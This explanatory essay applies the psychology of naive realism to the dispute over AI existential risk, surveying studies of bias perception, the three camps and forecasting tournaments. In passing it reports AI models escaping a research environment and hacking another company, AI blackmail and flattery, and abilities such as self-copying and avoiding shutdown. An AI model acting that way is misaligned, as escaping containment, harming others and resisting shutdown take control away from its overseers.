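# Naive realism in disputes over AI existential risk

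## What is naive realism, and who disagrees about AI risk?

In social psychology, naive realism is the belief that one sees the world as it is, so that people who disagree must be uninformed, irrational or biased. Lee Ross and his colleagues gave the term this meaning in the 1990s. Philosophers use the same term for the theory that we see objects directly, with no mental representation in between. Ross studied naive realism as a source of misunderstanding and conflict, both of which are common in the argument over AI. People disagree about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and many of them attribute the other side's position to a flaw in the people who hold it.

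Ross and his colleague Andrew Ward broke the belief into three tenets, which Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, set out roughly like this:

1. I see things objectively, as they are.
2. Other reasonable people who have the same information will see them as I do, or at least should.
3. If they don't, the reason lies in them: they are uninformed, irrational or biased.

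People tend to explain disagreement first by the other side's lack of information, and then by its ideology or self-interest. Emily Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, imagines someone who supports a welfare reform bill and believes that only the bill's merits persuaded them. When a colleague opposes it, the supporter first wonders whether the colleague has missed some essential fact. If the colleague has heard all the same facts, the supporter concludes that ideology or self-interest must be at work. Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003), in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, describe the same sequence, in which the naive realist expects opponents to agree once they know more and suspects their motives if they don't.

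Ignorance sometimes does explain a disagreement, but people are poor judges of who is ignorant. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read arguments for both options, while others read only the arguments for one. Those who had about half the information felt just as well informed as those who had all of it, and were slightly more confident in their recommendation. Compared with the full-information group, support for a merger was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the arguments for it and 32 points lower among people who read only the arguments against. Every group also expected most other people, between 62 and 68 percent on average, to choose as they had, which is a small example of the second tenet. When some of the half-informed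 participants then read the missing arguments, about a third ended up favoring the option they had not first read about.

Thinking oneself right is not in itself a mistake. Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020), in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, concede that this conviction is close to a tautology, since to believe something is to think it true, and that in many disputes one party has the better facts and arguments. They call it an illusion to think that one's own side, unlike the other, sees the matter unfiltered by its own perspective. Someone who is right about AI can therefore still badly misjudge why other people disagree.

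### The bias blind spot

Naive realism contributes to what psychologists call the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people's judgment than in one's own. In the research that Pronin reviews, college students read descriptions of several biases and rated themselves less prone to each than both the average American and the other students in their seminar. Travelers at an international airport thought they were less biased than the other people there that day. Doctors accepted that gifts from drug companies influence doctors, but believed that they personally could resist.

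Wanting to look good explains part of this blind spot. Pronin traces the rest to two other sources, and the less obvious one is introspection. Biases mostly operate outside awareness, so people who search their own minds for a biased motive find none and take that as evidence that they are fair. When judging others, they go by behavior and by general ideas of what drives people. This is partly because we can't read other minds, but the blind spot persists even when people get detailed access to what someone else was thinking, because they trust their own introspections and discount the other person's.

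The other source is naive realism itself. If I believe my view simply reflects the facts, I will conclude that the more someone disagrees with me, the more wrong they are about the facts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American students rated fellow students as more biased the more they disagreed with them about how to respond to terrorism. People do sometimes admit that their background shaped their opinions, but in the affirmative action debate, as Sherman and colleagues note, both sides treat their own experience as a source of insight and their opponents' experience as a source of distortion.

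Warning people about a bias does little to help. Teaching them that they can't detect their own bias through introspection works better, and in one experiment it eliminated the blind spot. When Pronin wrote, it was still an open question whether people who learn this then correct their judgments.

### How disagreement turns into hostility

Schwalbe and colleagues followed supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, along with some undecided voters, through the 2016 presidential debates. They surveyed 870 people on the day of the first debate, 696 of them again the next day, and 509 on the day after the last debate, a little over three weeks later. Participants rated how much seven influences had shaped the views of the average Trump supporter and the average Clinton supporter. Three influences were good (careful consideration, knowledge of facts and history, the good of the country) and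 four were bad (biased media coverage, misinformation, propaganda, self-interest). Each group's score is the average rating of the good influences minus the average rating of the bad ones. A score above zero means that participants thought good influences had shaped the group's views more than bad ones had.

Partisans gave their own side +1.24 and the other side −3.00. The gap was nearly the same in both camps, at 4.16 points among Trump supporters and 4.29 among Clinton supporters. Among very strong supporters it was wider and less symmetrical, at 6.43 points for Trump's and 5.57 for Clinton's. Undecided voters put both camps below zero, at −1.93 for Trump supporters and −1.52 for Clinton supporters. If undecided voters are treated as a rough neutral reference, partisans erred more in flattering their own side than in running down the other. That assumption is generous, since undecided voters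 may just have been cynical about politics.

A gap of this kind could reflect real differences between the average supporters of two candidates. A second study, with about 1,700 people, makes that explanation less likely. Each participant read a blog post supporting either Trump or Clinton. The researchers had written the two posts to be equally good, and undecided voters rated their authors about the same. Partisans scored the author at +2.66 when the post favored their candidate and −1.57 when it favored the opponent.

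The scores from the first survey also predicted what people did later. Schwalbe and colleagues compared participants one standard deviation above the average gap with participants one standard deviation below it:

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Said their own candidate won the debates | 91% | 64% |
| Chose a free book favoring the other candidate | 15.9% | 40.2% |
| Switched sides or became undecided | 1.1% | 15.4% |

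People with a large gap also tended to become stronger supporters of their candidate over the 24 days. The correlation was weak (0.15), but it held after controlling for initial support. The participants were paid online volunteers, and because the study was correlational, it can't establish that believing in one's own objectivity causes polarization. The ratings of influences also correlated above 0.75 with ratings of personal traits such as honesty, so some of what the researchers measured may be dislike.

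Experiments by Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, come closer to a causal account. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, a summary for general readers, describes them. Participants first read a university president's position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought her, and it made no significant difference whether her position was moderate or extreme. Other participants read a psychological profile that portrayed a US senator as either prone to bias or relatively objective, and said how they would deal with the senator, who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Nearly everyone preferred cooperation, but those who read that the senator was prone to bias were more willing to attack the senator's credibility and less willing to listen. Participants also judged an opponent who used such tactics to be more biased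 than one who cooperated, and felt more like hitting back, so perceived bias and conflict can reinforce each other.

Kennedy and Pronin call this the bias-perception conflict spiral, in which each side responds with hostility to the bias it sees in the other, and the other side takes that hostility as evidence of bias. The participants only described what they would do, which is weaker evidence than watching them do it. Still, the experimenters changed only how biased the opponent seemed, and this changed how participants wanted to treat the opponent.

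Calling opponents biased can mean that they are unintelligent or that they are immoral, and it matters which. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,660 Americans rated both parties or both ideological camps on six terms for unintelligence, such as "illogical", and six for immorality, such as "have bad intentions". In the representative sample, opponents scored 4.35 out of 7 for unintelligence and 3.98 for immorality. Democrats and Republicans both showed this pattern, and it held in the other three studies. The difference is modest, and a Pew poll that asked people to compare the other party with the average American found the reverse. In that poll, 55 percent of Republicans called Democrats more immoral, but only 36 percent called them more unintelligent, and Democrats' answers about Republicans leaned the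 same way. Hartman and colleagues suspect that the poll's wording explains the discrepancy. The finding that people distinguish the two charges when they rate opponents seems solid, though when they rate their own side, they mostly merge the two into a single judgment of good or bad.

The charges of ignorance and bad faith also call for different replies, because information can correct ignorance but not bad faith. Clearing someone of ignorance may even make people think worse of them. In one experiment in *Political polarization*, a 2023 paper on how knowing something distorts our view of people who don't, participants judged opponents who knew the same facts as they did more harshly than ignorant opponents. Another experiment in the paper, with a less direct comparison, found no such effect.

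### The three camps in the AI dispute

Almost all of this evidence comes from American party politics or related disputes such as affirmative action. Nobody in these studies answered a question about AI, so applying the findings to AI risk is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the tenets describe how people handle disagreement in general. But voters know which side they are on and who the other side is, whereas the AI dispute has at least three camps without clear boundaries, and many of the people in it are specialists who have read their opponents' work.

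The concerned think there is a substantial probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They usually worry that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make them reliably safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if companies continue with anything like present methods. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Opponents call both men doomers. Many of the concerned dislike the word because it suggests fatalism, and most of them think people can still prevent the catastrophe. The camp also includes leaders of the AI industry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

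Skeptics think AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe this century, whatever they think of its other harms. Their reasons differ. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expects machines to match human intelligence eventually but thinks engineers will be able to keep them under control. The linguist Emily Bender regards much of the talk about machine intelligence as hype and wants attention on the harm that AI companies do now. The label is awkward for both. "AI skeptic" often means someone who doubts that the technology will amount to much, which doesn't describe LeCun, and Bender is worried about AI. The easiest explanation in the third tenet, that the other side is uninformed, doesn't fit the disagreement between LeCun and Hinton. They come from the same field and did much of the same foundational work, so neither can plausibly say that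 the other doesn't know how neural networks function.

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and regard delay as the greater danger. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, helped start the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Some people in this camp proudly call themselves accelerationists, while others prefer "techno-optimist", partly because accelerationism was already the name of an older and darker strand of political philosophy. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed "d/acc", which calls for speeding up defensive technologies in particular, so it is unclear whether he belongs with the accelerationists or the concerned.

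Skeptics and accelerationists are distinct camps, though they are easy to confuse because both reject the case for slowing down to prevent extinction. Andreessen belongs to both, but Bender is a skeptic who does not want AI companies to move faster. Someone can also think the danger is real and still want speed, for medical progress or because they fear that a rival state will get there first. A survey like the one from 2016, with one set of ratings for "my side" and one for "the other side", would need substantial redesign to measure naive realism among these people, because someone like Bender would have to say which of the two other camps she was rating.

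## How does each camp explain the others' views, and when is it right?

Each of the three camps has an explanation for why the others are wrong. The concerned say that skeptics don't know the arguments, and that money and status sway the people who build AI. Skeptics say that the concerned hold a belief that developed in a small, closed community and that no evidence could change. Accelerationists say that warnings of catastrophe help big AI companies get rules that shut out their competitors. Most people who make these charges also make arguments about AI itself, and those arguments can be right whatever anyone's motives are.

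### What the camps say about each other

Field (2025) suggests in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The accusation about money is usually harsher. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, retells a *New Yorker* story about Page Hedley, an adviser who in 2017 showed OpenAI's executives a plan for avoiding an arms race between AI labs. As Hedley remembers it, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

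The skeptics' most developed text is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are also accelerationists: they founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Much of the essay is about the risk itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced creatures with desires nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can only select genes, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so developers should get something much closer to what they train for. They also argue that the bad behavior the book lists, such as blackmail and flattery, is human rather than alien, and that AI will gain power gradually, giving developers time to find and fix problems.

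Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have reinterpreted their theory to fit each new finding, and that their method is closer to theology than to science. This criticism of how the two think is still partly about evidence, and Barnett and colleagues say it would be unfair to dismiss them simply as religious leaders. One reader replied that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to rest partly on logic.

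The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to both camps. If one theory predicts disaster only once AI can overpower people, and its rival predicts that things will still go well at that point, no earlier event can fully decide between them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and added new controls. People concerned about existential risk can cite the escape as support for their view, though Barnett and colleagues could cite OpenAI's response as support for theirs.

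Other critics write more about the people who believe in the risk than about the risk itself. Some describe a subculture that formed around Yudkowsky's writings, whose members went on to work in the AI labs. That may well explain why many people came to believe in the risk, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* goes furthest, claiming that Yudkowsky and Soares "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct" and that an anti-human worldview drives their campaign. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* instead treats the truth of the book's central claim as the only question that matters.

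Marc Andreessen made the accelerationists' charge in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, by comparing people who warn about AI to two groups that supported Prohibition. Baptists thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers made money selling it illegally. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely fear AI, while his bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and open-source rivals. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. He also disputed the risk itself, arguing that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own.

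Officials and executives have repeated the charge since. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own benefit. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, but Kahn reports that he also argued that a federal AI agency would make companies queue for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. The strength of those policy arguments doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

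A month later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of AI leaders who warn of doom, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). Huang appears to reason as the third tenet describes, inferring a dishonest motive because he sees no honest ground for the warnings. He also put the chance of doom at zero, but he was talking about the world ending by 2030, not later in the century (Revell 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

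### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it.

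People who knew the idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The difference looks larger in a related comparison, where 15 percent of people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than humans) thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

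*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because some have been exposed to safety ideas more than others. But the correlation can't show whether reading about AI safety makes people worried or worried people are more likely to read about it. A person's job could also explain both the reading and the worry. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, and they could account for much of a correlation this small even though they made up only 9 percent of the sample. Field found most of them through the fellowship that funded his study. The response rate was about 10 percent, so it is also hard to know how well any of the groups represents its profession.

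In the survey's one experiment, Field randomly assigned people to read one of four short passages, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of how a real education in the subject would affect people, but the result gives little support to the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they saw the arguments. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so skeptics could accuse them of ignorance in return.

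A public event at Harvard in March 2026 gives a different picture. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the case for expecting extinction, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. They asked for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject:

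| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This supports part of the ignorance charge, since newcomers became more worried when they heard the arguments. But before the event, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than people who knew less, as one would expect them to be if ignorance were the main source of doubt. Afterward, the attendees who knew more were, if anything, less worried than the newcomers. Most of the experts may have kept their answers because they already knew the arguments, and since only two of the ten changed theirs, the apparent drop in the experts' worry is weak evidence of a real change.

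The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, there was no control group, and the speaker helped write up the results. Newcomers gained the most confidence too, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after an evening with only one invited speaker, who took one side. Gehlbach and colleagues' half-informed participants felt they knew enough about the school merger, so the newcomers' confidence may not mean they understood the dispute.

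### Who gains from which view?

Every camp has a financial stake in the dispute, and the sums are enormous. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and by August the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so a slowdown would cost it a great deal of business. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander mentions this in a parenthesis, right after noting that Hinton and Bengio turned to warning the public. The aside gives readers a reason to discount LeCun's view because of his money, although Alexander's essay rejects discounting the views of people concerned about AI risk in the same way.

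People concerned about the risk have money at stake too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety work, mostly from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many researchers and campaigners depend on such grants and would struggle to keep their jobs if they decided that the risk was negligible. Yudkowsky and Soares have a bestselling book, and their institute depends on donations. These sums are tiny compared with Anthropic's valuation, but a salary can matter as much to an employee as a fortune does to an investor.

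Alexander argues against the theory that AI risk is a corporate plot by citing people who risked money for their position. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though he risked losing $2 million in equity. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He adds that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

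Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that companies invented the fear to make money. It is weaker against the claim that they now use that fear, because a company can benefit in 2026 from a belief that was sincere in 2013 by choosing when to voice it and which laws to recommend. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes two companies that call for regulation while they seek public favor, try to shape their own safety rules and move toward stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the story that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as the military use of AI.

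Some people who support regulation also suspect capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants AI regulated but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, criticizes a bill that Anthropic reportedly offered to lawmakers. The bill, which Merchant calls a bad joke, would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Sacks, by contrast, accuses Anthropic of wanting rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. Self-interest could explain a proposal for either lenient or strict rules, so we can predict very little from that motive alone about what a company will ask for.

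Looking at the proposals themselves is more useful. Amodei says Anthropic tries to put the burden on the leading companies, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms with low revenue or less capable models. Anyone can check this by reading the bills and working out which companies would have to comply and what it would cost them. If small competitors would bear most of the cost, Sacks has a good case, no matter how early Amodei started to worry.

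### When a charge of bias is sound

A conflict of interest is a good reason to give less weight to what someone says, but it doesn't refute their arguments. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a developer would say "the risk is low" with probability 0.9 if the risk really is low and with probability 0.8 if it is high. A listener starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. After the developer says that the risk is low, the probability that this is true is

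0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

The listener's confidence that the risk is low should rise from 50 to about 53 percent. The developer would have said nearly the same thing whether the risk was high or low, so the statement is weak evidence that it is low. To treat the statement as evidence that the risk is high, the listener would have to believe that developers are more likely to call the risk low when it is high than when it is low.

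If the same developer instead says the risk is high, the effect is larger. The developer would say this with probability 0.1 if the risk is low and 0.2 if it is high, so the listener should think there is a 67 percent chance that it is high. People who speak against their own interests deserve more attention for this reason, and much of the quarrel over regulatory capture is about whether AI companies are doing so when they warn of risk. Alexander thinks many of their warnings do go against their interests. If Andreessen and Sacks are right that alarm is profitable, the warnings are much weaker evidence.

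None of this applies to an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Whether training gives developers finer control than evolution has over genes doesn't depend on what Mechanize sells. Motives still matter when an argument relies on facts that only the speaker can see, such as a company's private test results, or when the speaker may have left out opposing evidence.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that it can be reasonable to think opponents biased because of what one believes about the subject, even without evidence of bias beyond the disagreement itself. He understands bias as a systematic departure from some norm, such as accuracy. If I have good reason to think that AI is very dangerous, and someone repeatedly underrates the danger, then on my view their mistakes all go in the same direction. I can hardly keep that view and deny that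 their judgment is skewed. On this account, seeing more bias in opponents than in oneself doesn't have to come from the bias blind spot.

The opponent can reason the same way. A skeptic with considered reasons for thinking AI safe will find that people worried about AI always err toward alarm. Each side may be reasonable in thinking the other biased, but neither can use that conclusion as further evidence about AI, because it came from their view of AI. Kelly's argument also doesn't support inferring bad faith from bias. A bathroom scale that always reads two pounds light is biased in his sense, but it has no motives. Claiming that someone is lying or has sold out requires evidence about that person, such as a private statement that contradicts a public one.

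### Different premises, held in good faith

People can also disagree because they start from different premises, without anyone being ignorant or corrupt. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for those premises in the Lex Fridman podcast, where many prominent people have discussed AI. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the points where the two could not both be right. Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 had contradictory conclusions.

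Some disagreements would disappear if the two sides settled another one. Koçak and colleagues call the ones that would remain roots, and they compared how often each type of premise was a root with how often it appeared in the arguments at all:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
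| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Guests spent much of their time on current facts, but they disagreed less about these than about what AI will do and why. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good AI systems will counter bad ones, as spam filters stop spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modify themselves, and he thinks that one failure could be final. A reasonable person could be calm or frightened depending on whose premises they accept.

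This is evidence against the simplest form of the ignorance charge, at least for people prominent enough to appear on the podcast. Values could matter more than the figures suggest, since speakers often leave them unstated, though the models were also meant to recover unstated premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models then classified the disagreements.

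Koçak and colleagues studied what people said and make no claim about why they said it. A guest with a stake in an AI company may find gradual progress easier to believe in, and one who has spent twenty years warning about AI may find sudden disaster easier to imagine. Still, opponents who know they disagree about whether failures will be recoverable can look for evidence on that question, which they can't do if they only have a theory about each other's motives. They may still disagree afterward, since forecasters from both sides who took part in such an exchange understood each other's arguments but remained far apart.

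## What happened when the concerned and the skeptical tried to persuade each other?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on one of these threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. The organizers gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments.

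Neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Experts also gave higher odds of extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much larger for AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

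Some readers blamed ignorance. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and he doubted that a couple of months' discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum popular with the concerned, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them. Other readers complained that the experts in general also talked too much to people who shared their worldview.

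### Eight weeks of argument

If these complaints are right, the two sides would move closer with more time and better opponents. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would shift their own. It published the results in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

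The researchers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved them. The researchers also looked for people who would collaborate well, so the participants may have been easier to talk to than most members of their camps. The study included no group of accelerationists.

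The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They tried to summarize each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Between calls they argued on a forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Because the skeptics got the extra reading and teaching, the study is a better test of whether they had missed the arguments than of whether the concerned live in a bubble.

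After eight weeks, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned. Among the skeptics, the median had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but the average had fallen from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

Much of even this small convergence was a response to the news. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously in the months after GPT-4 came out. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent. Of the other three, one had found evidence that *Homo sapiens* was less deadly to other human species than they had thought, one gave more weight to an AI takeover that leaves some people alive, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typo and one made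 no change. One of the four who lowered their forecasts had first raised theirs after discussing instrumental convergence, but later decided that regulation would probably slow the technology.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of movement: the groups misunderstood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, or they had different worldviews that went beyond AI.

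The two groups showed little sign of a basic misunderstanding. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics and concerned participants described the skeptical case in much the same way: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the argument for danger is mostly theoretical, and people have a good chance of keeping AI under control. They also largely agreed on what the case for concern was, citing fast progress, the difficulty of giving AI systems goals that match ours, and commercial pressure on developers to cut corners.

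Neither group summarized the other's case perfectly. The skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. The concerned group's summary doesn't include this among the skeptics' main points, although at least two of the concerned did mention how slowly AI might spread through the economy. The concerned argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and the skeptics' summary has no clear equivalent. The groups turned out to be far apart on both points.

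The researchers judged for themselves how well the summaries matched, rather than asking participants whether they recognized their own views in the other side's version, as an ideological Turing test would require. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. Still, the skeptics had read the arguments, questioned specialists and debated for weeks, so it is hard to argue that they disagreed only because no one had explained the problem to them.

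We know less about what participants thought of each other. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some participants still thought their opponents misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. One skeptic's list of the best arguments against high risk included a claim about the concerned team rather than about AI, that the team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". But the researchers never asked participants how biased they thought the other group was, and people can be satisfied with a discussion partner they consider biased. We therefore can't tell from the study whether eight weeks of contact made anyone less of a naive realist.

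### What would change their minds?

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. Those two answers and their current forecast of the risk determine how high they should put it if the event doesn't happen.

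Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If the event would bring the forecast down to 6.2 percent, its absence must raise the forecast to 29.7 percent, because the two possibilities have to average out to what the participant believes now:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

To measure how good a crux is, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate how far the forecast should move on average. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

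value of information = 0.2 × D(6.2%, 25%) + 0.8 × D(29.7%, 25%) ≈ 0.013

Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth about 0.24 to this person, so the crux is roughly 5 percent as informative as knowing the outcome. The median concerned participant found their own best question about that informative. For the median skeptic, the figure was nearly 10 percent.

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. In a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2 percent faced a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR did find these abilities, the concerned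 participant would go up to 30.5 percent while the skeptic would barely move, so the gap would *grow* to 30.3 points. If it didn't, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's own forecasts into a 22 percent chance that METR would find the abilities, which gives an expected gap of

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

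The best shared crux would close about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, mainly because the concerned would become less worried if nothing alarming happened. The median skeptic would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if METR found these abilities, but saw only a 1 percent chance that it would.

A coherent skeptic should expect to finish most discussions near their original forecast, so the failure to converge isn't in itself a sign of stubbornness or bias, though it also doesn't show that the original forecast was sensible. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't coherently expect more than a 10 percent chance of their forecast ever rising above 1 percent, because a larger chance would by itself make their average future forecast higher than 0.1 percent. One skeptic ran into this problem during the project. They said on a call that there was perhaps a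 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized that their forecast must be too low and decided to multiply it by ten.

People also seem to be poor at predicting what will change their minds, so the crux values are rough estimates at best. The concerned often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered theirs that same spring because policymakers were paying attention. The researchers also asked the concerned what their forecasts would be if AI caused two escalating disasters before 2030. The median answer was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought, but 17 percent when they were asked to think for about an hour, which is lower than where the group began.

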